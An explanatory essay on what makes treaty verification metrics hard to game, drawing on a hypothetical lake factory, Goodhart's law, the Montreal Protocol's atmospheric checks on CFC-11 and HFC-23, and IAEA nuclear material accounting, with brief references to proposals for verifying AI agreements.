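# What made treaty verification metrics resistant to gaming, and whether AI metrics qualify

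## What a treaty measures and how a measure can be gamed

Many international agreements limit something that governments can count. The parties agree on a quantity and a limit, each party reports its own figure, and inspectors, scientists or rival governments check it. Such agreements cover ozone-depleting chemicals, enriched uranium, national greenhouse gas emissions and the capital of banks. Proposals for governing artificial intelligence would add the computation used to train a model, stocks of specialised chips, scores on tests of what a model can do, and counts of incidents. Anyone under a limit has a reason to make the count look better than the facts, and this is much easier with some counts than with others.

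### A factory on a lake

Suppose two countries share a lake, and a factory on one shore makes a solvent, some of which leaks into the water and kills fish. The countries agree that the factory may make at most 1,000 tonnes a year. The harm is the dead fish, but the rule limits the tonnes of solvent made, which are the *controlled quantity*. Each January the factory's owner submits a *declaration*, the owner's own report of how much the factory made, which this year is 980 tonnes. The other country does not want to rely on that report, so it samples the lake as an *independent check*, a measurement that bears on the same activity and does not depend on the declaration.

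Independent checks often measure a quantity related to the one the treaty controls. Suppose samples imply that 40 tonnes of solvent entered the lake during the year. If 4 per cent of output leaks, the factory made 1,000 tonnes. But if experts know only that the leak rate is between 3 and 5 per cent, output could be anywhere from 800 to about 1,330 tonnes, and they cannot tell whether the factory complied with a 1,000-tonne limit or exceeded it by a third. Purchase records for the raw material would narrow the range, provided the factory has only one supplier.

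The quantity a treaty controls is a *proxy* for the harm, which negotiators choose because it tends to go with the harm. In nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow, the main unit of account was the delivery vehicle (the missile, submarine or bomber), as *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains. People tend to remember those treaties for their warhead ceilings, but agreed counting rules dealt with warheads only indirectly. Negotiators focused on delivery vehicles because they wanted above all to rule out a surprise first strike, and a warhead in storage cannot take part in one.

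Parties can therefore comply fully with a limit that still fails to achieve its purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that this applies to their own proposals, and that after inspectors confirm that a party kept a technical rule, someone still has to show that the rule addresses the danger.

### Measurability, manipulability and scientific consensus

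*Measurability* is how precisely, cheaply and quickly someone other than the owner can determine a quantity. The amount of solvent that has settled in the lake bed is hard to measure in this sense, even though chemists in both countries agree on how to analyse the mud and on what the solvent does to fish eggs, and the owner can lower the figure only by leaking less. An outsider would need hundreds of core samples and perhaps a year of laboratory work, and by then another year's solvent would be in the water.

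In 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete nuclear test ban would have needed inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Even when scientists can supply an error rate, governments still have to decide whether it is acceptable.

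*Manipulability* is how far the regulated party can move the number without changing what the number stands for. Suppose the two countries had instead limited the solvent in the factory's storage tanks on 31 December, as a guide to how much might spill. A visitor could read the gauges in an afternoon, and engineers on both sides would agree that fuller tanks make for bigger spills. But the owner could take the solvent away by lorry on 30 December and bring it back on 2 January, so even an accurate reading would be almost useless as a guide to how much might spill.

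*Scientific consensus* means that the rival parties' experts agree on how to measure a quantity and how it relates to the harm. A survey of the lake's fish might be cheap and precise, and the owner cannot fake live fish. But if one country's biologists blame the solvent for the decline and the other's blame overfishing and warm summers, the countries cannot use the survey to settle anything about the factory.

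This last difficulty tends to grow as the measure moves closer to the harm. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for a scheme to cool the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Effects on climate and people matter more to policy than the change in the planet's energy balance, but estimates of them also depend more on models. Most of the paper's authors work for Stardust Labs, which has a stake in the technology, but the point holds whether or not the technology is a good idea. In the lake example, a cap on tonnes produced is easier to agree on than a limit on dead fish because it measures the harm less directly.

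### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is *correct* if what the owner declared is true, and *complete* if the owner declared everything that the rule covers. If the factory did make 980 tonnes, the declaration is correct, but it is still incomplete if the owner has an undeclared second plant.

To check a declaration's correctness, an inspector starts with a list of the declared items and their location. Suppose an owner declares 500 sealed drums and misstates the contents of 25. An inspector who opens 50 at random has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one misstated drum, with a tenth of the work of opening them all. Bilateral arms control treaties have worked this way. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the parties regularly exchanged data on every item under the treaty, and inspectors verified enough of them to have an acceptable probability of catching inaccuracies.

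Inspectors checking completeness have no such list to sample from, because the plants they are looking for may not exist. They have to search, and finding nothing is stronger evidence the more likely the search was to find a plant if there was one. Suppose the neighbouring country puts the chance of a secret plant at 10 per cent, and a search finds nothing. If the search would find such a plant half the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If it would find one nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. No search brings it to zero, and rivals may well disagree about both the initial suspicion and the power of the search. Completeness is therefore the harder of the two to verify, because it requires showing that something is absent.

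The distinction comes from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. In 1991 inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a country under IAEA inspection. Mayhew and colleagues write that the system had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. The IAEA has acknowledged that the methods it had developed up to the early 1990s had limited ability to deal with completeness, although its legal mandate already covered all of a state's nuclear material.

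The same issue arose in South Africa, which had dismantled its weapons voluntarily and needed others to believe that it had declared everything. It therefore gave inspectors access "any time, anywhere" to reconstruct what it had done. According to the US Department of Energy (2021) timeline, the agency's governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should verify that declarations were both correct and complete.

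The second task remains unfinished in many countries. The European Union noted in *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that the IAEA has reached its broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, for 75 states. The IAEA is still evaluating 63 more, even though they have accepted the wider access that the conclusion requires. An open evaluation is not an accusation, but it does show how long it can take to establish that something is absent, even when a state is willing to be inspected.

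### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In a later account, posted on a banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

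The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think it arguably came first. Campbell held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is much stronger than Goodhart's own claim, since it implies that every treaty metric fails as soon as it is written into a treaty. Goodhart described a tendency, so we need evidence to tell how far and how fast a given measure has decayed. He also noted, as Strathern's version does not, that authorities that set a target often want to show they have met it,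 and may hold back from acting when they see the regulated party manipulating the result. In the lake example, the government that hosts the factory may be slow to look for a breach.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which the relation can collapse. They write *G* for the goal and *M* for the metric. The regulator cannot act on *G* directly, so it accepts whatever scores at least some threshold *c* on *M*. Then:

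- *Regressional*: the metric is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, in the example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will end up with some tall players who are not much good.
- *Extremal*: the relation held over the ordinary range and fails outside it. A formula that links wind speed to height near the ground stops working above the atmospheric boundary layer.
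- *Causal*: the regulator's own action breaks the link. A teacher who raises pupils' grades by hand has changed the metric and taught nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims exploits the metric. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

In the regressional case, if goal and noise both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then on average half of any outstanding score is luck. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both seem right, because the discount corrects the average but cannot show which of two equal scorers was lucky.

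Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to game the metric deliberately. In the lake example, a very tight cap might push the factory into stop-start running, which leaks more per tonne than steady running (extremal). Or the authorities might pay for a filter on the outflow pipe where they take their samples, and see the readings drop while solvent keeps seeping through the ground (causal). In both cases the readings improve more than the water does, even though every report is honest. A gap between a treaty's metric and its purpose is therefore not proof of cheating. The variants can also overlap, since a party that wants to game a metric will often do it by deliberately causing one of the other three.

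### False reports, exemptions, timing and labels

*Gaming* means improving the reported number without making the real-world change the rule was meant to produce. The crudest way is false reporting, such as when a factory makes 1,200 tonnes and declares 980. This breaks the rule, and a good enough inspection can expose it.

Using an exemption is different because every figure in the declaration may be true. Suppose the cap does not apply to solvent for medical use. If hospitals really need 50 tonnes, an owner who makes 50 extra tonnes for them is doing what the drafters intended, which is hardly gaming. If 300 tonnes leave the factory labelled as medical solvent and end up in paint shops, the exemption has become a way round the cap. If the rule covers only the label at the factory gate, an audit of the factory will find nothing wrong. Someone has to track the drums after they leave, or the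 parties have to rewrite the exemption.

The owner can also change timing or labels while staying within the letter of the rule, for example by holding back the December batch until 2 January, or by selling the solvent at 60 per cent strength under a product name that is not on the treaty's list. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) recounts a well-known case from the 2005 election campaign, about doctors' appointments in England. The government had set a target that general practitioners should see patients within 48 hours. A voter told Tony Blair that, as a result, patients in many places could not book more than 48 hours ahead. Recorded waits could therefore meet the target even though patients who wanted to plan a visit were worse off.

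Targets based on past performance can also be gamed. Bevan and Hood describe "ratchet effects" in Soviet planning, where planners based next year's target on last year's output, so a sensible manager beat the target by a little and never by a lot. The lake agreement would create the opposite incentive if it set the cap as a percentage of output in a future base year, because the owner would benefit from running the factory at full capacity until that year ended. Bevan and Hood also describe a threshold effect, in which those who are doing better than the target let their performance decline towards it. A plant that used to make 600 tonnes may come to treat 1,000 as its allowance.

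Bevan and Hood argue that when the figures show a target met, a regulator who does not know how many of the people reporting are honest cannot tell which of four situations applies. All may be well, the measured part may have improved at the expense of unmeasured parts, the number may be accurate but the target's purpose defeated, or the target may have been missed and the data manipulated to hide it. An independent check on the controlled quantity helps most with the fourth situation. The second and third call for a measurement closer to the harm.

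### The legal standing of the Basel rules

The bank capital rules are not a treaty but standards set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), a forum of central banks and bank supervisors. Under its *Charter*, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* sets out that the charter is not a treaty either and that the committee has no legal personality. Members commit to putting the standards into domestic law by an agreed date. A bank that falls short therefore breaks its own country's rules, without any state breaching an international obligation.

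They still belong in the comparison because they pose the same measurement problem. Authorities in many countries, including some outside the committee, apply a common definition of a number. The regulated party calculates its own figure and gains by making it look better, and supervisors have to decide how far to believe it. The regulated party is also a private company with a commercial interest in the result, as most developers of advanced AI are, whereas treaties on chemicals, uranium and emissions bind governments first. The lack of a treaty does matter after a bad number comes to light, since a country that weakens the standard for its own banks answers to its fellow members' reviews and not to a court.

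## Ozone-depleting chemicals and the check from the air

Unlike the Basel standards, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty, binding on the states that have joined it. It aims to protect the ozone layer from industrial chemicals that carry chlorine and bromine high into the atmosphere. The protocol limits how many tonnes of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume. It sets no country a target for ozone itself, although the yearly news is about the size of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

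Ozone itself would have been a poor quantity for the treaty to control, partly because it varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. At its worst, the layer was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. But the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the protocol, attributes the shape of the 2026 hole to a strong and persistent polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica. Because ozone loss varies with these winds, it is a bad guide to what any government did last year. It also reflects decades of emissions from every country, so nobody could divide the blame.

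### Tonnes weighted by harm

The protocol's formula, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone depleting potential. This is the ozone that a tonne of the chemical destroys, relative to a tonne of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used widely to blow insulating foam. Each country then adds up the results within each group of chemicals:

*production = sum of (tonnes made × ozone depleting potential)*

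*consumption = production + imports − exports*

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with an ozone-depletion potential of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8. Its production is 100 + 40 = 140 weighted tonnes. If it also imports 20 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-113, its consumption is 140 + 20 − 24 = 136 weighted tonnes.

A country that imports a chemical and leaves it unused in a warehouse has still "consumed" it in this sense. Officials therefore need figures only from factories and ports, and don't have to count refrigerators and spray cans. The definition also means that two countries report each shipment. The exporter gains by overstating what it shipped and the importer by understating what it received, so a false figure from one should fail to match the other's. Since 1993 countries have not been able to subtract exports to states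 outside the treaty, which no party would count as imports.

Article 7 of the protocol requires every party to report these quantities each year, and these reports serve as declarations. The protocol has no inspectors of its own to visit factories and check the reports. The most important independent check comes from scientists who measure the chemicals in the air.

### How air samples reveal emissions

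Researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collect air about once a week in pairs of flasks at 12 remote sites, from Greenland to the South Pole, and analyse it in a laboratory in Colorado. A separate international network makes its own measurements. From the concentration of a gas and the speed at which it is changing, they can work out how much of the gas the world must be emitting:

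*emissions = change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)*

The second term is the amount of CFC-11 destroyed naturally each year. Sunlight in the stratosphere breaks it down slowly, so it has a lifetime of roughly half a century. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used 57.5 years.

The paper's published figures are enough for a rough version of the calculation. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,300 tonnes. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration averaged about 247 parts per trillion, or 6 million tonnes, of which sunlight would destroy about 104,000 tonnes a year. But the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year, which is only 51,000 tonnes. New emissions must have made up the difference of 53,000 tonnes a year. The paper's estimate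 is 54,000, give or take 3,000.

By 2016 the concentration was about 230 parts per trillion, and sunlight would destroy about 97,000 tonnes a year. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration fell by only 1.0 part per trillion a year, or 24,000 tonnes, which implies emissions of about 73,000 tonnes a year. The paper gives a similar figure, 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016. It covers slightly different years and treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere as separate boxes.

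The least certain number in this calculation is the lifetime, which could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. A lifetime of 52 years would raise both estimates by about 10,000 tonnes but hardly change the increase between them. Scientists can therefore be much surer that emissions rose than of their exact level.

The other difficulty is that a change in the weather can look like a rise in emissions. If less air circulates through the stratosphere, sunlight destroys less CFC-11 and more of it stays in the atmosphere. Comparing the hemispheres helps to tell the two causes apart. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern air contains slightly more of any gas that factories are still releasing. For CFC-11, the difference between the hemispheres grew by 50 per cent after 2012. It did not grow when Montzka and colleagues simulated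 the atmosphere with real winds and constant emissions. They still concluded that changes in circulation could account for as much as half of the increase in emissions they had calculated.

To find out where a gas comes from, researchers look at short-lived peaks in the readings. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 began after 2012 to rise and fall together with HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, which industry in eastern Asia emits in large amounts. It had not done so before. A station closer to the source can do better. Suppose a weather model shows that emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year from one province would add 0.2 parts per trillion to Tuesday's reading at the station, and the reading is 1.0 above the background. If the wind crossed no other source, the province is emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year. Real winds cross many sources, so researchers write one such equation for each reading:

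*reading above background = sum over regions of (emissions × effect of that region on the reading)*

Researchers then look for the set of regional emissions that best fits all the readings. The method works only for regions whose air regularly reaches a station.

### CFC-11

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the protocol required production to end worldwide by 2010. Old foam still held about 1.4 million tonnes of the gas in 2008 and leaked it slowly, so some emissions were bound to continue. Total emissions should have declined as the foam emptied, but they held steady at about 54,000 tonnes a year until 2012 and then rose to 67,000. This was the first sustained increase in emissions of any of the three most abundant CFCs since controls began in the late 1980s.

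Air samples measure emissions, while the protocol limits production, so Montzka and colleagues had to rule out other explanations before they could say that someone was making CFC-11. Old foam could account for the figures only if the share of gas leaking out each year had doubled in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings could speed up leakage, but that should appear first in rich countries, and US emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014. Factories can also make a little CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, though probably not nearly enough. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was unreported new production.

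A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate much of the increase. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest with confidence, because much of the world had no station close enough.

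Emissions then fell. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, estimated global emissions in 2019 at about 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that the region's emissions had also returned to their earlier level.

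CFC-11 is the best evidence that the check works, but the check was slow. Emissions rose after 2012, but the first paper showing a problem came out in May 2018, more than five years later, and the paper locating much of it came out in May 2019. Part of the delay is unavoidable with this method, because an estimate for one year needs measurements up to the middle of the next, and winds might explain a single unusual year. The delay was tolerable for this gas because, even if emissions were 13,000 tonnes a year too high for the whole period, the excess was little more than 1 per cent of the CFC-11 already in the air. The hidden production was probably larger than the excess emissions, though, because new foam traps most of its gas and leaks it over decades.

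### HFC-23

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. It does not harm the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it has an atmospheric lifetime of 222 years, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The parties brought it under the protocol with the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Since a factory cannot make HCFC-22 without making some HFC-23, the amendment deals with emissions instead of production. Under Article 3, a country counts the HFC-23 that escapes from leaks, vents and incinerators, but not what the factory captures to use, store or destroy.

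In 2024 countries reported 1,003 tonnes of these emissions, but the true total is many times higher. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, by two of the protocol's scientific advisers and their colleagues (Montzka, Burkholder et al., 2025), estimated that the world emitted 14,200 tonnes in 2023, when countries reported 959. The estimate is easy to check because the gas lasts so long that almost all of it stays in the air. One part per trillion of HFC-23 weighs about 12,400 tonnes. The concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion in 2023, which is about 12,000 tonnes, and natural destruction removed about another 2,000. Even a large error in the gas's estimated lifetime would hardly change the total.

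The protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) returned to the problem a year later. Its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), published in September, puts emissions at about 14,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, using figures from the 2026 ozone assessment. That assessment's executive summary is already public, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

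Countries have to report only emissions from plants that make certain chemicals, so other sources could account for some of the gap. TEAP therefore added estimates for every other source it knew of, including chip factories, fire extinguishers and the manufacture of Teflon. With reported emissions included, the total still came to only 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. The gas is hard to track. HCFC-22 plants, for example, also produce hydrochloric acid. If the acid contained 0.02 per cent HFC-23 and nobody treated it, about 700 tonnes of HFC-23 a year could leave the factories in the acid and escape wherever customers used it. Leaks of this size are too small to close the gap. About 10,000 tonnes a year remain unexplained, equivalent to nearly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and TEAP asks whether the reports to the secretariat are complete.

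From 1995 to 2014, HFC-23 emissions measured in the air differed from those expected from countries' reports by only 700 tonnes a year on average. For part of that time, factories could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, and a UN scheme verified the amounts. The gap widened in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes a year by the end of the decade. Over the same years, a few developing countries reported a huge increase in the HFC-23 that their factories destroyed or used. Emissions should have dropped steeply if those reports were right, but measured emissions rose to a peak of about 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019.

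At least some of the destruction appears to have happened. Countries reported that their factories generated about 24,400 tonnes in 2023. If the factories had released all of it, emissions would have been at least that high, so they must have destroyed or used some 10,000 tonnes. Either the factories destroyed less than reported, or another source grew at just the right time to offset the improvement. The first explanation seems more likely to me, but neither panel has established it.

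Regional measurements explain only part of the gap. Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 for the whole country, a difference that makes up around 40 per cent of the global gap. South Korea, western Japan and north-western Europe also emitted more than their governments reported, but the amounts were small. Montzka and colleagues could assign only 43 per cent of global emissions to a region. The rest may come from other parts of China, from sources that nobody has identified, or from countries without a recent atmospheric estimate, including India, Mexico, Russia and the United States. India reports zero emissions. Mexico reported 128.5 tonnes in 2021 and 0.0004 tonnes (400 grams) in 2024. A good incinerator might explain such low figures, but for now outsiders have no measurements to check them against.

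The limit on CFC-11 production was zero, so evidence of sustained new production was evidence of a breach. Even a complete map of HFC-23 emissions, however, might not prove that anyone broke the rules, because the parties promised only to destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable". Megumi Seki, who heads the secretariat, told Inside Climate News that this phrase "is not defined in the Protocol or in decisions by the parties" (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*). There are no reduction targets either, although incinerators can destroy 99 per cent or more of the gas. TEAP adds that countries describe their methods too vaguely for anyone to be confident that they all count the same things.

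The parties have argued about the gap at successive annual meetings. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on terms for host countries and made no decision.

### Chemicals used to make other chemicals

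The protocol's definition of production leaves out feedstocks, which are chemicals that a factory uses up entirely in making other chemicals. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape into the air, and find that far more does. TEAP now takes 3.6 per cent as the most likely figure for losses in production, transport and use.

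Factories made about 990,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 for use as feedstock in 2024. Emissions would have been about 5,000 tonnes if 0.5 per cent of that escaped, and about 35,000 tonnes if 3.6 per cent did. HCFC-22 has an ozone depleting potential of 0.055, so 35,000 tonnes would do about as much damage to the ozone layer as 1,900 tonnes of CFC-11. That is well below the CFC-11 increase after 2012, but other feedstocks, such as carbon tetrachloride with a potential of 1.1, are far more harmful per tonne.

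The exemption now covers most of the world's HCFC-22 production. In developed countries, production for controlled uses fell from a peak of 297,000 tonnes in 1995 to less than 400 in 2023. But world production for all purposes was about 1.18 million tonnes in 2023, and 83 per cent of it was feedstock. The secretariat credits the protocol with phasing out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but that figure excludes feedstock. Making HCFC-22 also produces some HFC-23, whether or not the HCFC-22 counts towards a limit.

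These companies are not gaming the rule, and neither is the factory owner in the lake example who makes extra solvent for hospitals. The drafters underestimated the leaks, and the exempt industry grew large enough for that error to matter.

### Measurability, manipulability and consensus in the ozone rules

An outsider cannot easily measure how much of a chemical a country produces, but can measure global emissions very precisely. For CFC-11, the uncertainty from sampling is about 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes a year. A hidden plant that released a few hundred tonnes would escape notice, at least until its plume reached a nearby station. The check is therefore good at catching only large, lasting violations. It is also much better at showing that someone has broken the rules than at identifying who did.

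A government or company can falsify a report about as easily under this treaty as under any other, but it cannot falsify measurements of the air over Hawaii and the South Pole, because foreign scientists take the samples themselves. To improve the atmospheric figure, a producer has to emit less. It could do that by capturing its gas while continuing to produce it. The measurements would then miss a breach of the production limit, though the ozone layer would be no worse off until the gas escaped. Governments have more influence over regional estimates, because stations need hosts and researchers need access to data. The dispute over new stations has left large areas unmonitored, though it need not be an attempt to hide anything, since the parties also disagreed about money and liability.

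Scientific consensus is the protocol's greatest strength. Rival countries accept the same weights for the harm each chemical does, and their experts sit on the same panels. The committee that prepared TEAP's report on HFC-23 had a Chinese co-chair and a member from China's environment ministry, alongside Americans, Indians and Europeans. It accepted that about 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 were unaccounted for, even though much of the known discrepancy lies in China. There is still no agreement on the cause, because what countries must report is much less closely linked to what scientists measure for HFC-23 than it was for CFC-11. For feedstock, the weak point was the leak rate, which the drafters assumed even though they could have tested it against atmospheric measurements.

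## Uranium enrichment and the accounting of nuclear material

Foreign scientists could detect hidden CFC-11 production because the gas escapes and spreads around the world. Enriched uranium mostly stays in cylinders inside guarded buildings, so inspectors can measure it only if the owner lets them in. The IAEA carries out these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections and accounting rules, known as safeguards, for all their nuclear material.

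The NPT sets no limit on uranium enrichment, although news reports about the treaty usually give an enrichment level, such as the 60 per cent that Iran first reached in 2021. The treaty forbids diversion, which means moving nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The controlled quantity is therefore the number of kilograms diverted, and the limit is zero. Limits on enrichment come from other sources. Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers capped it at 3.67 per cent, and UN Security Council resolutions require Iran to stop enriching altogether.

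### Enrichment level and the 20 per cent line

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction much more easily. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235:

*enrichment level = mass of uranium-235 ÷ mass of all uranium*

Iran's power reactor at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

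Laboratories measure the enrichment level with a mass spectrometer. The instrument gives the atoms in a sample an electric charge and separates them by mass, so that it detects uranium-235 and uranium-238 separately. The ratio of the two signals gives the level. Some versions of the method need only a trillionth of a gram. Because the result is a ratio, the laboratory does not need to know how much uranium is in the plant, or even in the sample. The IAEA has its own laboratories in Austria and uses others in its member states, so scientists from rival countries can analyse the same material.

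The owner of the uranium has almost no way to lower its measured enrichment without changing the material. Blending uranium enriched to 60 per cent with natural uranium would lower the reading, but it would also make the material less dangerous, so it would not be gaming.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) classifies uranium as low enriched if it contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235, and as high enriched at 20 per cent or above. The agency treats high enriched uranium as material that someone could use in a weapon without enriching it further. The threshold is a convention, since uranium doesn't change suddenly at 20 per cent, but it has a large effect on how the IAEA counts a stockpile.

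### The significant quantity

The IAEA counts nuclear material in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. Inspectors use these values to plan their work, and aim to detect the diversion of one significant quantity or more.

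Iran's stockpile shows how the unit works. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This estimate is in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the agency's governing board. If all of it was at 60 per cent:

*440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235*

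*264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities*

Iran also had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 20 per cent, which contained up to 36.8 kg of uranium-235. This came to about 1.5 significant quantities if the enrichment was exactly 20 per cent but about 0.5 if it was 19.9 per cent, a threefold change in the count for a difference that hardly matters physically.

Experts disagree about whether the values are too high. The nuclear specialist George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake a significant quantity for the minimum amount needed for a weapon. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, half the IAEA's value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Thomas Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, cited earlier work at the Natural Resources Defense Council,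 an American environmental group, that argued for cutting the values for plutonium and high enriched uranium to about an eighth. The same Iranian stockpile of 60 per cent enriched uranium would then count as about eight times as many significant quantities.

An IAEA advisory group proposed the values in 1977 as provisional guidelines. They have lasted partly because lowering them would be expensive. Moore estimates that halving the value for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of money. The decision is also political, because member states would have to pay for the extra inspections and admit more inspectors. Critics have a good case that 8 kg of plutonium is too generous, but a lower value would not make measurements more accurate, and accounting at the largest plants cannot reliably detect a loss of even 8 kg.

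### Material balance accounting

Nuclear accounting, which some proposals would copy for AI chips, works much like stocktaking in a shop. The operator divides a plant into areas and closes the accounts for each one at intervals, usually once a year:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 5,000 kg and ships 4,900 kg. According to its books, 1,100 kg should be left, but staff weigh the stock and find 1,096 kg, leaving 4 kg unaccounted for.

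A gap of 4 kg does not mean that anyone took the uranium, because scales are imperfect and the factory handles powder and scrap as well as finished fuel. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.3 per cent at a uranium fuel factory, or 15 kg in this example, so 4 kg is unremarkable. A gap of 60 kg would be four times the expected error and would need an explanation. The gap can also be negative, when staff find more uranium than they expect from the books. At most reactors the gap should be exactly zero, because the fuel comes in separate items that inspectors can count.

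Inspectors check the operator's figures by weighing containers themselves and sending samples to the IAEA's laboratories. They also test the operator's measuring equipment. The IAEA matches shipment records with receipt records, as the Ozone Secretariat can for trade in CFCs.

The expected error depends on the type of plant. It is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment and 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. For stores of nuclear waste it is 25 per cent. A 1 per cent error sounds small, but a large plant handles a great deal of plutonium. Cochran gives about 80 tonnes of used fuel a year for a pilot plant and ten times as much for some commercial plants. About 1 per cent of the fuel is plutonium:

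| | Pilot plant | Large commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Used fuel processed per year | 80 tonnes | 800 tonnes |
| Plutonium in that fuel | 800 kg | 8,000 kg |
| 1 per cent error | 8 kg | 80 kg |
| Error in significant quantities | 1 | 10 |

Even an error of 0.5 per cent at the large plant would be 40 kg, or five significant quantities. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kg, an honest operator's accounts will be wrong by more than 80 kg about one year in three. Inspectors could therefore infer almost nothing from an annual gap of 8 kg.

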